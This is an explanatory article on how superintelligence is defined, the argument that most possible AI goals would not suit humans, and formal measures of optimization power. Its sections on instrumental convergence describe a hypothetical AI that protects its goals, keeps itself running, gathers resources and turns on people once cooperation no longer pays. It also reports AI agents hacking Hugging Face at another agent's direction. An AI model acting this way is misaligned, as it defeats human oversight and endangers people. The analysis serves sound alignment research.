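# What counts as superintelligence, and whether most possible AIs would not do what humans want

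## Superintelligence, goals and alignment

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The statistician I. J. Good proposed an early version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions require much more capability than artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI roughly as capable as a human across the range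 of cognitive tasks.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good goes on to call this machine the last invention people need ever make, but only if it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later writing on superintelligence is about whether that condition, or something like it, would hold.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes intelligence in terms of optimization power, the ability to steer the future into outcomes that rank high in a preference ordering (a ranking of outcomes from worst to best). The chess computer Deep Blue could steer a game into positions it labelled as wins while Garry Kasparov tried to steer the game elsewhere. Capability in this sense is relative to some ranking, which raises the question of what it means for a machine to have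 such a ranking.

### What it means for an AI to have a goal

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) attributes goals to AI agents, programs that work independently towards some end, but not to calculators or compilers. Many people's first reaction is that no software has goals, and that any goal belongs to the person running it. Yet when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by Levine's account the goal came from another AI agent, not from any human.

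This way of talking rests on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps describe and predict it. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) turns this into a two-part test. Describing the system in terms of beliefs and goals has to be useful, and the system has to adapt its behaviour robustly, in a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. The test doesn't require settling whether the system is conscious. Systems can also pass it to different degrees, since a thermostat pursues a temperature in a much weaker sense than a chess engine pursues checkmate.

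An AI can cause harm because it has a harmful goal or because it has a false belief. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone. It might carry a bomb if its goal is hostile. But even if it only aims to bring someone a pizza, it can cause an accident if an error in its map leads it to leave the pizza on a busy road. The argument about superintelligence is mainly about harmful goals, because a far more capable system should have fewer false beliefs.

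MacDermott and colleagues give a mathematical version of the intentional stance, which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticize in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Let D be a system's decisions and U a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The system is goal-directed towards U to the extent that the hypothesis "D is optimizing U" predicts the probabilities of its decisions. A mouse that turns at random in a maze gets the minimum score for the goal of reaching the cheese, and a mouse that always makes the uniquely best turn gets the maximum.

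A mouse searching a maze for cheese may be after one particular piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and the turns it makes fit all three goals. If the maze has no cheese, every route is as good as every other, so random wandering looks the same as a determined search. This is an old problem in machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) recounts that Ng and Russell called it "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions would make any observed behaviour optimal.

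Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a formal model fits the system. That may be right, but the argument about superintelligence mostly doesn't need an objective measure, since concern about a machine can rest on a description of its goal that predicts what it will do. The cheese problem still shows that descriptions that fit all the behavior seen so far can give different predictions for the next situation. It also leaves the number of "different goals" dependent on how finely one divides them, which complicates the claim that most goals are bad.

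A separate doubt is that language models, the systems behind current chatbots, may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats this as a reason to deny that they have real beliefs and desires, but leaves the question largely to empirical study. The objection is stronger against chatbots than against a hypothetical superintelligence, because a system without stable aims would have trouble steering the world toward any particular outcome and so would hardly count as superintelligent by the optimization standard.

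Observing a system's behaviour also becomes less informative as the system becomes more capable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that a system with the wrong objectives may still be competent, compliant and even helpful, because good behaviour serves those objectives.

### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal, as money does for most people. To show how strange a machine's final goals could be, Bostrom (2012) describes in *The Superintelligent Will* an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever.

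Bostrom thinks even harmless-sounding goals like these could be dangerous because of the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of agents will probably pursue them. An agent whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to keep existing, because otherwise it can't calculate any more. It also has a reason to protect that goal, because a future self that wanted something else would stop calculating. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would all help it calculate faster. None of this requires anything like a survival instinct. Bostrom compares pursuing these instrumental goals to filing a tax return, which is useful to people with all sorts of aims although nobody has a drive to do it.

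Even an agent with a modest goal may keep using more resources. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could use extra resources to count them repeatedly, and if counting has no downside for the agent and no other action would serve its goal better, it has no reason to stop. Bostrom states that the thesis has limits. An agent that can't easily acquire resources, or that faces rivals of similar power, may not find expansion worthwhile.

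The argument is about final goals because instrumental good behaviour lasts only as long as circumstances reward it. The pi-calculating AI might cooperate with people for years if cooperation yields the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from getting rid of them, it would, on Bostrom's analysis, turn on them at once.

### Three senses of "does what humans want"

Researchers call an AI aligned when it wants, or reliably does, what humans want, but they don't all use the term in the same sense. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, interests, and values. Three broader senses are enough here.

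In the most ambitious sense of alignment, an AI would share human values and pursue what humans care about for its own sake. Someone would then have to decide whose values it should share. Gabriel's candidates include the aggregate interest of everyone weighted towards the worst-off, human virtue, and an ethic built on relationships, which would sometimes lead to different actions.

An AI might instead obey instructions, but hardly anyone wants it to follow them literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent that had learned to maximize its score circled collecting points and never finished the race. So the usual goal is for the AI to do what the person meant. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This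 definition concerns the AI's motive, not its skill, so an assistant who buys apples because it sincerely believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges.

An AI could obey people without sharing their values, just as a hired worker can do everything the employer asks and care only about the wage. An obedient AI will carry out a malicious request unless something else restrains it, which Gabriel gives as one reason to limit how far an AI should follow people's intentions.

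In the least demanding sense, an AI does what humans want if it produces outcomes they can live with. Gabriel calls a view of this kind minimalist alignment, which means tying the AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoiding unsafe outcomes. An AI could meet this standard while falling well short of what people would most like. It might even ignore their orders, so long as it left them safe and reasonably free.

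How hard it is to give an AI suitable goals depends on whether they must match human values in detail or only lead to a tolerable world. Many more goals would meet the looser standard. How many more depends partly on instrumental convergence. If an AI indifferent to humans would still take the resources they live on, then indifferent goals would not lead to a tolerable world, and the number of goals that would is closer to the number that match human values in detail.

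### The argument

With these terms in place, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. A superintelligence steers outcomes far better than humans do.
2. High capability is compatible with almost any final goal.
3. Few of the possible final goals are acceptable to humans.
4. The process that makes AIs does not pick reliably from those few.
5. So a superintelligence that people build without solving this problem would probably not do what they want.

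Premise 1 matters because people can usually switch off or retrain a weak system with a bad goal. Premise 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is meant to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. Premise 3 is associated with the idea that human minds form a small, tight cluster in a much larger space of possible minds.

Premises 2 and 3 are about what is possible, while the conclusion is about what is likely. Almost every possible arrangement of letters is gibberish, but novels contain readable sentences because novelists don't choose letters at random. Let A be the set of goals that humans could accept. Premise 3 is about μ(A), the share of all possible goals that lie in A, where μ is a measure (a rule that assigns a size to each set of possibilities). The conclusion is about p(A), the probability that the process people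 actually use produces an AI whose goal lies in A. Even if μ(A) is tiny, p(A) could have any value from 0 to 1, so the argument depends on premise 4, the only premise that connects the two.

Bostrom explains in a footnote to his 2012 paper that the orthogonality thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary or human-respecting goal. He also describes two ways a superintelligence could have a predictable goal. Its designers might be competent enough to install the one they intended, or the machine might begin as a detailed copy of a human brain and inherit that person's motives, though Bostrom warns that the copying could corrupt them. In either case, premises 2 and 3 could be true and premise 4 false.

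Yudkowsky sets out four theses that largely overlap with the premises above. They are the orthogonality thesis, the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that an AI could improve itself very fast by human standards, and the claim that human values are too complex for any short description to capture. Premise 4 is not among them, so his conclusion is conditional. He says an enormous amount depends on whether designers can give the first self-improving AI stable goals and transfer human values into it. He thinks both should be possible "in principle and in difficult practice".

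Bostrom goes further in one place, writing that a machine that values only the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. That is a claim about the process, so it belongs under premise 4. It is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, because computing pi takes much less to specify than promoting human welfare. But developers of current AI systems mostly train a model on data and reward, and any goal it has results from that training. Many algorithms fit the training data, and Levine presents which one training selects as an open mathematical question. Nor can we assume that the goal matches the training objective. Christiano points out that evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that humans try to maximize it.

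The wording of premise 4 leaves another gap. A training process that landed in A nine times out of ten would be unreliable by any standard suited to a superintelligence, but the conclusion would still be false, because the machine would probably have acceptable goals. To justify the word "probably" in the conclusion, the argument needs p(A) to be below one half. One could argue that training barely distinguishes between acceptable and unacceptable goals, so p(A) is low because A is small. Or one could give a specific reason why training favours unacceptable goals. A critic can accept premises 1 to 3 and deny both claims.

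Different kinds of evidence are relevant to different premises. Premise 1 is close to true by definition, and tests of AI systems can show whether anything yet fits the definition. The support for premise 2 is mostly conceptual argument, although one capable system with a bizarre goal would also help to establish it. Premise 3 rests on conceptual argument and on theorems about goals drawn at random. Observing real AIs provides little evidence about it, because the AIs that companies build are nothing like a fair sample of the AIs that could exist. Observation is much more useful for premise 4. Experiments that train a model and then check which goal it learned provide direct evidence, as does the conduct of deployed systems, though an AI may behave well only as a means to some other goal. Human evolution is also relevant to premise 4, but it is a single precedent and a rather different process.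 Surveys of researchers are indirect evidence about the conclusion as a whole, since they record what informed people believe and usually not which premise persuaded them.

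## Measuring optimization power in bits

Optimization power is a measure of how small a target a process hits among all possible outcomes. Yudkowsky proposed a way to quantify it in a blog post, *Optimization* (2008), and added detail a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). If the measure works, it gives meaning to the claim that a superintelligence steers outcomes far better than humans do, without assuming that the machine thinks like a human or would do well on a test written for humans.

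### The calculation

The calculation needs a preference ordering and a measure over the outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, the simplest measure just counts them. The steps are:

1. Take the outcome x that the process achieved.
2. Collect every outcome that ranks at least as high as x, including x itself.
3. Divide the size of this collection by the size of the whole space. The result is the chance that a random pick would do at least as well.
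4. Take minus the logarithm of that share, in base 2.

With Ω for the space of outcomes and μ for the measure, the optimization power of x is

OP(x) = −log₂ [ μ({y : y ranks at least as high as x}) / μ(Ω) ]

Each bit is one halving of the space of possible outcomes. An outcome in the top half scores 1 bit, one in the top quarter scores 2, and one in about the top millionth scores 20. The worst possible outcome scores 0 bits, because every possible outcome is at least as good.

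Suppose a machine has to sort ten numbered cards, and it prefers orders with fewer pairs of cards the wrong way round. Ten cards have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and this is what the machine earns for some of them:

| Result | Orders at least as good | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect order | 1 | 21.8 |
| One swap of neighbouring cards away from perfect | 10 | 18.5 |
| Just inside the top 1% | 36,288 | 6.6 |
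| Just inside the top half | 1,814,400 | 1 |

The score always depends on how the possible outcomes are ranked. If the machine's only goal were to put card 1 on top, a tenth of all orders would be equally good, and the perfectly sorted deck would score only 3.3 bits.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky points out that matching a Shakespeare play by shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion tries. The logarithm also makes scores add up across separate tasks. Two perfectly sorted decks are one result in 3,628,800², which comes to 43.6 bits, twice the score for one deck. For imperfect results, the addition isn't always exact. If each deck lands right at the edge of the top 1%, and the machine ranks pairs of decks by the sum of their two percentiles, then a pair with a slightly worse first deck and a slightly better second deck counts as equally good.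 The original pair therefore earns about 12.3 bits, not 13.3.

A score also indicates how many random tries it would take to match the outcome by luck. The best of n random tries lands, on average, in the top 1/(n+1) of outcomes, so reaching b bits takes roughly 2^b tries. Reaching 20 bits takes about a million tries, and reaching 300 bits takes more tries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yudkowsky therefore treats highly optimized outcomes as strong evidence that some optimizer produced them.

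A commenter under the October post pointed out that an outcome can be unlikely to arise by chance and still be evidence against an optimizer. Suppose you know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and you see a 10-bit outcome. Chance produces something that good only once in 1,024 tries, but an optimizer would have done much better. The bits only give the probability of doing this well without an optimizer, and inferring an optimizer also requires the probability of this particular outcome with one. So when a machine that people believe to be very powerful gets a mediocre result, they may have overestimated it, or they may be scoring the result against a preference ranking the machine doesn't have.

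### The list of outcomes and the baseline

Counting outcomes makes the score depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. With eight possible outcomes, the best one earns 3 bits. If the worst outcome is split into 1,017 trivially different variants, there are 1,024 outcomes and the best one earns 10 bits, although neither the machine nor the world has changed. Similarly, when a program has to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can, printing 0 earns 33.2 bits if the printer has room for ten digits, but 66.4 bits if it has room for twenty.

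Using probabilities instead of counts removes the problem with trivial variants. If the worst outcome had a 1/8 chance of happening, its 1,017 variants share that 1/8 between them, and the best outcome still earns 3 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several ways to define optimization power, scores results against a default distribution p. This is a set of beliefs about what would happen if the agent did nothing, or took some default action. The score for x becomes

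OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summing over every y that ranks at least as high as x,

so 2 bits means that the default chance of doing this well was a quarter. Yudkowsky had the same idea in 2008, when he wrote that the measure should describe the "unoptimized probabilities".

But someone has to choose p, the default distribution. It is easier to get a taco in Berkeley than in the desert, so under a sensible p, getting one in the desert would count for more bits. To choose that p, you must already know how likely a taco is to turn up in each place without anyone trying. The commenter who raised this example under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thinks that finding the right default distribution is basically the whole problem of saying what makes some tasks harder than others.

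An honest forecast doesn't work as the baseline either. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will get there. His forecast already includes the arrival, so the arrival earns almost no bits relative to it. To measure the friend's optimization, he has to imagine a driver who turns at random, with the same car and streets. That requires deciding what counts as part of the agent, which is easy for a driver but would be harder for an AI that acts through hired people, other programs and companies.

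The trouble is smaller when the aim is to compare a machine with a human. Suppose both work on the same problem, with the same ranking and the same measure, and the machine gets the better result. The difference between their scores is

OP(machine) − OP(human) = log₂ [ μ(outcomes at least as good as the human's) / μ(outcomes at least as good as the machine's) ].

The gap between the machine's score and the human's does not depend on how many outcomes are worse than the human's result. In the example with eight outcomes, the best beats the second best by 1 bit, even if we split the worst outcome into 1,017 variants. The gap does still depend on how finely we divide the good outcomes. Even so, "the machine hit a target a thousandth the size of the human's" is a safer statement than any absolute score. A definition of superintelligence needs only this comparison and a decision about how large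 the gap has to be.

People make this kind of comparison without noticing. Yudkowsky observes that people give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, no matter how hard a chimpanzee would find it, because their brains compute it without apparent effort. He thinks people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress at all partly because they set zero at what any person could do, and the programs scored below that.

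### Rank without value

The formula depends only on how the outcomes are ranked, not on how much better one is than another. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions are equally likely at first, setting the switch correctly counts as 1 bit of optimization, while sorting ten cards counts as 21.8 bits.

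The formula was never meant to measure importance, so that apparently absurd result is less serious than the difficulty with risky choices. Suppose an agent values three outcomes, equally likely by default, at 0, 3 and 4. These outcomes score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits respectively. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the best and the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by its expected number of bits, which gives 0.58 for the safe action and 0.79 for the gamble. But the safe action is worth 3 to the agent and the gamble only 2, so an agent that chose well by its own values would get the lower score.

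A commenter on the post argued that this isn't really a defect, because optimization just means moving up an ordering, as natural selection does without comparing gambles. An agent that has to choose between a 70% chance of one thing and a 60% chance of another also needs a utility function. The distinction seems right but doesn't help much here, since any superintelligence worth worrying about would choose under uncertainty all the time.

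Yudkowsky's separate version for such cases ranks all possible plans, instead of outcomes, by expected utility and measures the share that are at least as good as the plan the agent chose. The expected utilities depend on somebody's probabilities. If the agent knows more than the person scoring it, some of its best plans will look poor, and the person will underestimate it. According to *Optimization*, the main sign of this is that the agent keeps doing better on average than the person expected from its plans. Anyone trying to measure a superintelligence would face this problem.

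### Working out what the system wants

These scores are meaningless without the right preference ordering, and we can't directly observe a machine's preferences. If someone flips a coin 30 times and writes down the result, the coin scores 30 bits of optimization relative to an ordering that ranks exactly that sequence highest. This is the degeneracy problem again. The economist Robin Hanson raised it in a comment on the September post, though he added that it doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

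Yudkowsky's answer uses the length of descriptions. A message that records everything a system does can include a statement of what the system wants and how powerful it is, but this is worth including only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than its own length. Attributing a preference to the coin doesn't help, because naming one particular sequence of 30 flips takes about 30 bits, the same as listing the flips. Saying that a chess program wants to win and plays very well does help, because the statement is short and helps to predict the end of thousands of games. This also suggests studying an unfamiliar machine by using part of the evidence to guess its preferences, another part to estimate its power, and the rest to test both guesses.

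Attributing preferences to a coin that always lands heads doesn't help describe it, since "it always lands heads" is already as short as possible. Describing a system by its goals is most useful when people can't trace its response to every possible disturbance but can still predict where it will end up. For example, if a road is closed, a friend driving to the airport will still get there by another route. The method fails when outcomes can't be ranked consistently. Yudkowsky gives a biological example in which gene variant A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A population that cycles through these variants isn't optimizing anything, even though it keeps changing.

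An observer can sometimes detect optimization without knowing the final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery whose power cables are flexible superconductors that work at high temperatures. A person could recognize these as a very good way to move electricity without knowing what the aliens use it for. This kind of evidence depends on instrumental goals that many agents share, so it could reveal a powerful AI before anyone knew its final goal.

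By design, the score doesn't depend on whether the goal is good. An AI that only counts grains of sand on Boracay could in principle score as many bits as one that cures diseases, so a high score isn't evidence that humans would like the result. This makes the orthogonality thesis easy to state, but it doesn't support the thesis, because being able to score a highly capable sand-counting AI doesn't show that anyone could build one.

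### Solved games, efficiency and breadth

Under the October post, a commenter asked about the shape of the problem, comparing two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and one with many, where higher points are preferred. Reaching the top of the single hill only requires walking uphill. Finding the highest of many peaks seems to take a more powerful optimizer, even if a random pick is equally unlikely to land on either target. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, not how hard the space is to search by a particular method, since a problem that defeats one kind of mind may be routine for another.

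Computer scientists had recently produced a program that plays provably correct checkers from the standard opening position. One participant in the discussion argued that if an easy, mechanical method involves no optimization, then playing checkers requires none, since the program solves it as predictably as water runs downhill. Another replied that a problem can have a known solution and still require optimization to produce that solution.

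The checkers case fails as an objection to the formula. The program gets results that random moves would rarely get, so the formula assigns it bits even though its method is known. The case does show that bits don't measure how hard or impressive a performance is. Yudkowsky agrees, and says that impressiveness is a more complicated idea that has a lot to do with humans in particular. For Deep Blue's programmers, writing the program was a single achievement, but the program had to search for good moves in every game.

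Ranking programs by bits alone can put the less clever one first. Suppose a program must print ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a beginner could write the program in a minute. If the digits must instead play as a pleasant song, many more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although the task is much harder.

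For reasons like these, Yudkowsky doesn't equate intelligence with optimization power. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds two requirements.

With unlimited time and computing power, the best method for most problems is to check every possibility, which takes no intelligence. To exclude this kind of brute force, Yudkowsky suggests measuring optimization power as before and then dividing by the resources used. He had once heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring an AI's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, and he thought this treated resources as achievements. By his standard, evolution is stupid even though nobody can yet build a butterfly, because it took an entire planet of species billions of years to do what engineers would do with far less.

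Dividing bits by computing steps is a crude way to allow for resources. Suppose one system achieves 40 bits with a trillion steps, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion steps. But blind guessing needs about 2^40 tries, or 1.1 trillion, to reach 40 bits, so the first system might be doing little better than guessing. Reaching 80 bits by blind guessing takes about 10^24 tries, so the second system can't be guessing and is better designed. Yudkowsky, who came up with this example, admitted that the division was handwaving and said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system counts as more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. Hanson wanted to borrow production functions from economics, which describe how output changes as each input changes. Yudkowsky worried that somebody would still have to put a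 value on the output, and a new hypothesis that nobody has yet understood has no market price.

The other requirement is breadth. Deep Blue could steer a chess game extremely well but nothing else. The phrase "cross-domain" excludes it, but comes with no rule for combining scores from different domains or deciding what counts as one domain.

Hanson also asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and political power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Raw bits don't distinguish them, because a foolish king gets more of what he wants than a brilliant peasant does and so scores higher. Efficiency is supposed to separate the two, because the king uses a kingdom's resources to get what he wants. But efficiency may not matter for the argument about superintelligence. Yudkowsky writes that people can discuss an AI that would harm or benefit humanity on a global scale using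 only the idea of a powerful optimization process. Such an AI could kill people whether or not it is "really intelligent". On that reasoning, the premise that a superintelligence steers outcomes far better than humans do is about raw power, and a wasteful AI running in an enormous data center could satisfy it.

### Later attempts

Most of the later proposals fix one of these weaknesses and leave others unresolved. Alex Flint's definition in *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) doesn't require separating an optimizer from the thing it optimizes, or saying what would have happened without the optimizer. Flint calls a physical system an optimizing system if it tends to reach a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, and still does so when something disturbs it. This definition is broad enough to include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. One can ask how small the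 target set is and how large a disturbance the system can withstand, but Flint's account doesn't combine the answers into a single number of bits.

John Wentworth, in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), tries to connect bits with utilities. Given any utility function u over finitely many outcomes, define a probability distribution q in which q(x) is proportional to 2^u(x), so that better outcomes get more probability. The number of bits needed to describe an outcome, using a code designed for q, is then

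−log₂ q(x) = constant − u(x).

Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing expected description length. An agent that steers towards what it values makes the world easier to describe in a code that gives shorter descriptions to the outcomes the agent prefers.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* identifies a flaw in this measure. Each extra unit of expected utility counts as an extra bit, but utilities have no natural unit, so the number of bits depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. An agent that values three outcomes at 0, 3 and 4 makes exactly the same choices as one that values them at 0, 6 and 8. Yet the safe action described earlier beats the gamble by 1 bit on the first scale and by 2 bits on the second.

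The post also tries to build utilities directly into Yudkowsky's formula. It measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome and calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as x. Rescaling the utilities no longer changes the score, but the score now depends on the worst outcome in the list, even if that outcome has zero probability. With three equally likely outcomes that have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits. Adding a catastrophe with a utility of minus a million and a probability of zero raises that score to 1.58 bits.

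In August 2023 a sequel to the post explained why the search had gone badly. It listed six conditions that a measure of an action's optimization power ought to meet:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Adding a constant to all the utilities changes nothing.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was by default scores zero.
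- An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- Choosing between two actions at random scores the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of each.

The sequel proves that a measure meets all six conditions only if it is expected utility on an adjusted scale, with the default at zero. A simple example is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between two fixed reference outcomes, much as the Celsius scale was built on the freezing and boiling points of water. Such measures exist, so the conditions don't contradict each other. But it appears impossible for a measure to meet them and also provide information that expected utility doesn't, which was the informal seventh condition. The sequel claims only moderately strong evidence for this, because the adjustment may depend on the default and the utilities in complicated ways, and some clever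 choice of adjustment might be interesting.

Yudkowsky's formula meets the two conditions about rescaling and the one about averages, and fails the other three. The choice between the safe action and the gamble already showed that a better action can score lower. The score can also jump when utilities barely change. If the best of three equally likely outcomes is slightly better than the second, it scores 1.58 bits, but if the two tie, it scores 0.58. How much these failures matter depends on what the measure is for. Someone who thinks optimization depends only on how outcomes are ranked won't mind that the formula fails conditions written for utilities. One critic doubted that higher expected utility should always mean more optimization, since robbing someone and getting away with it may be harder than doing a menial job that pays better.

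Scott Garrabrant, another AI alignment researcher, suggested giving up the condition about averages. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would make expected utility at least as high as the action achieved, so wasted effort does not raise the score. For the size of the change, the sequel uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, taken from the default to the new distribution. Oddly, this divergence is infinite for a machine that is certain to sort the ten cards perfectly, because the machine gives zero probability to orders that the default allowed. Taken in the other direction, the divergence is 21.8 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's score.

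### The Legg–Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is close enough to Yudkowsky's "cross-domain optimization" that the LessWrong Wiki uses one idea to explain the other. Legg and Hutter's formal definition also includes a rule for weighing the domains against each other, which Yudkowsky's phrase lacks.

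In their setup an agent π interacts with an environment e, which is a program. At each step the agent acts, and the program returns an observation and a reward. Write V(π, e) for the total reward that π can expect in e, on a scale from 0 to 1. Write K(e) for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces e, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) · V(π, e), summing over all computable environments e.

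Simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description has 1/1,024. An agent that does perfectly in the first and fails in the second therefore scores 128 times as much on the pair as an agent that does the reverse. The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief, and it keeps the sum finite even though there are infinitely many environments.

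The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity, and discards those that conflict with what it has seen. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the remaining hypotheses. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K(e) in general, but it is useful as an ideal to compare real agents with.

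The Legg–Hutter score doesn't require guessing what the agent wants, because the environment provides the reward. Rewards are numbers, so the score also reflects how much better one outcome is than another. However, it only measures how well an agent pursues the goals it receives. A brilliant agent that ignored its reward to count sand would score badly, but it would rate highly on Yudkowsky's measure, applied to the agent's own ranking of outcomes. The score also doesn't measure efficiency, so AIXI wouldn't be penalized for using unlimited computation.

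Legg and Hutter argued that their definition was objective and unbiased. That claim depends on K(e), the length of the shortest program for an environment, which varies with the programming language. Formally, one has to choose a reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs. In many uses of Kolmogorov complexity the choice hardly matters, because changing the machine changes each length by at most a constant number of bits, which is negligible next to the length of a long description. But most of the weight in the Legg–Hutter score is on environments with very short descriptions, and the length is in an exponent, so a shift of 100 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about 10^30.

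Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, there is a reference machine whose shortest programs describe a world in which any departure from that policy means zero reward forever after. This world can take up nearly all the weight, so an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI built with this machine would also do nothing, so it would never find out that the penalty isn't real. An AIXI built with an ordinary machine can score close to the minimum when the score is computed with a badly chosen one. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective, which is notable because Hutter helped invent it.

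These reference machines are contrived, and someone comparing real agents could choose a plain one and say which it was. Legg and Joel Veness did so with a test called AIQ, which estimates the score by sampling short programs on a simple machine and averaging an agent's rewards. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) thought this much more reasonable than Yudkowsky's measure, which he thought had little practical use. That is fair as a practical judgement. Yudkowsky himself says that nobody can calculate exact bits for most real problems, and he offers the measure as an ideal for other methods to approximate. But AIQ scores still depend on the chosen machine, just as bits depend on a baseline, so neither provides an absolute scale with a threshold for superintelligence.

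### Bostrom's other use of the term

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "optimization power" for something else, the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. He sets it against "recalcitrance", which is how strongly the system resists improvement:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The effort might come from the system's developers, from the rest of the world or, once it is capable enough, from the system itself. If the system provides most of the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, each gain in intelligence speeds up the next, and growth is exponential.

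Yudkowsky asks the same question about growth in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. In the most pessimistic case he describes, work w yields a return of only log(w), and progress gradually stalls. Blind search has returns of this kind, because each additional bit takes twice as many tries as the one before.

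Discussions of the intelligence explosion use "optimization power" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky's bits measure the result of optimization rather than the effort put in, which is what Bostrom means by the term. If a thousand engineers spend a year on an AI and fail to improve it, they have applied a lot of optimization power in Bostrom's sense but achieved 0 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, assuming the unimproved AI counts as the worst outcome.

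## Where definitions place the threshold

A score in bits can compare a machine with a human, but a definition of superintelligence must also specify which humans and tasks count and how big the machine's lead must be. Authors disagree about all of these and whether the system needs goals of its own. The choice of definition matters for the argument about superintelligence because a machine that outthinks any single scientist might still be easy for a government to shut down.

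### Better than whom

Good compared the ultraintelligent machine with the cleverest individual. Bostrom did much the same in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they aren't intellects and they do some things much worse than one person does, such as holding a real-time conversation. His better-known definition from 2014 mentions only "humans", without specifying which ones.

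The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen says in the Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* that a superintelligence would exceed leading experts across almost all areas of thought. He thinks AI already has human-level intelligence. In September 2026 he thought AI could become superintelligent within a year, though establishing that it had would take much broader testing.

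In October 2025 hundreds of public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They signed the Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) to halt the construction of AI data centers quotes this demand. The statement is about systems that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Signers did not have to decide whether "all humans" meant each human taken separately, which is close to Good's standard, or eight billion people working together, which is far more demanding.

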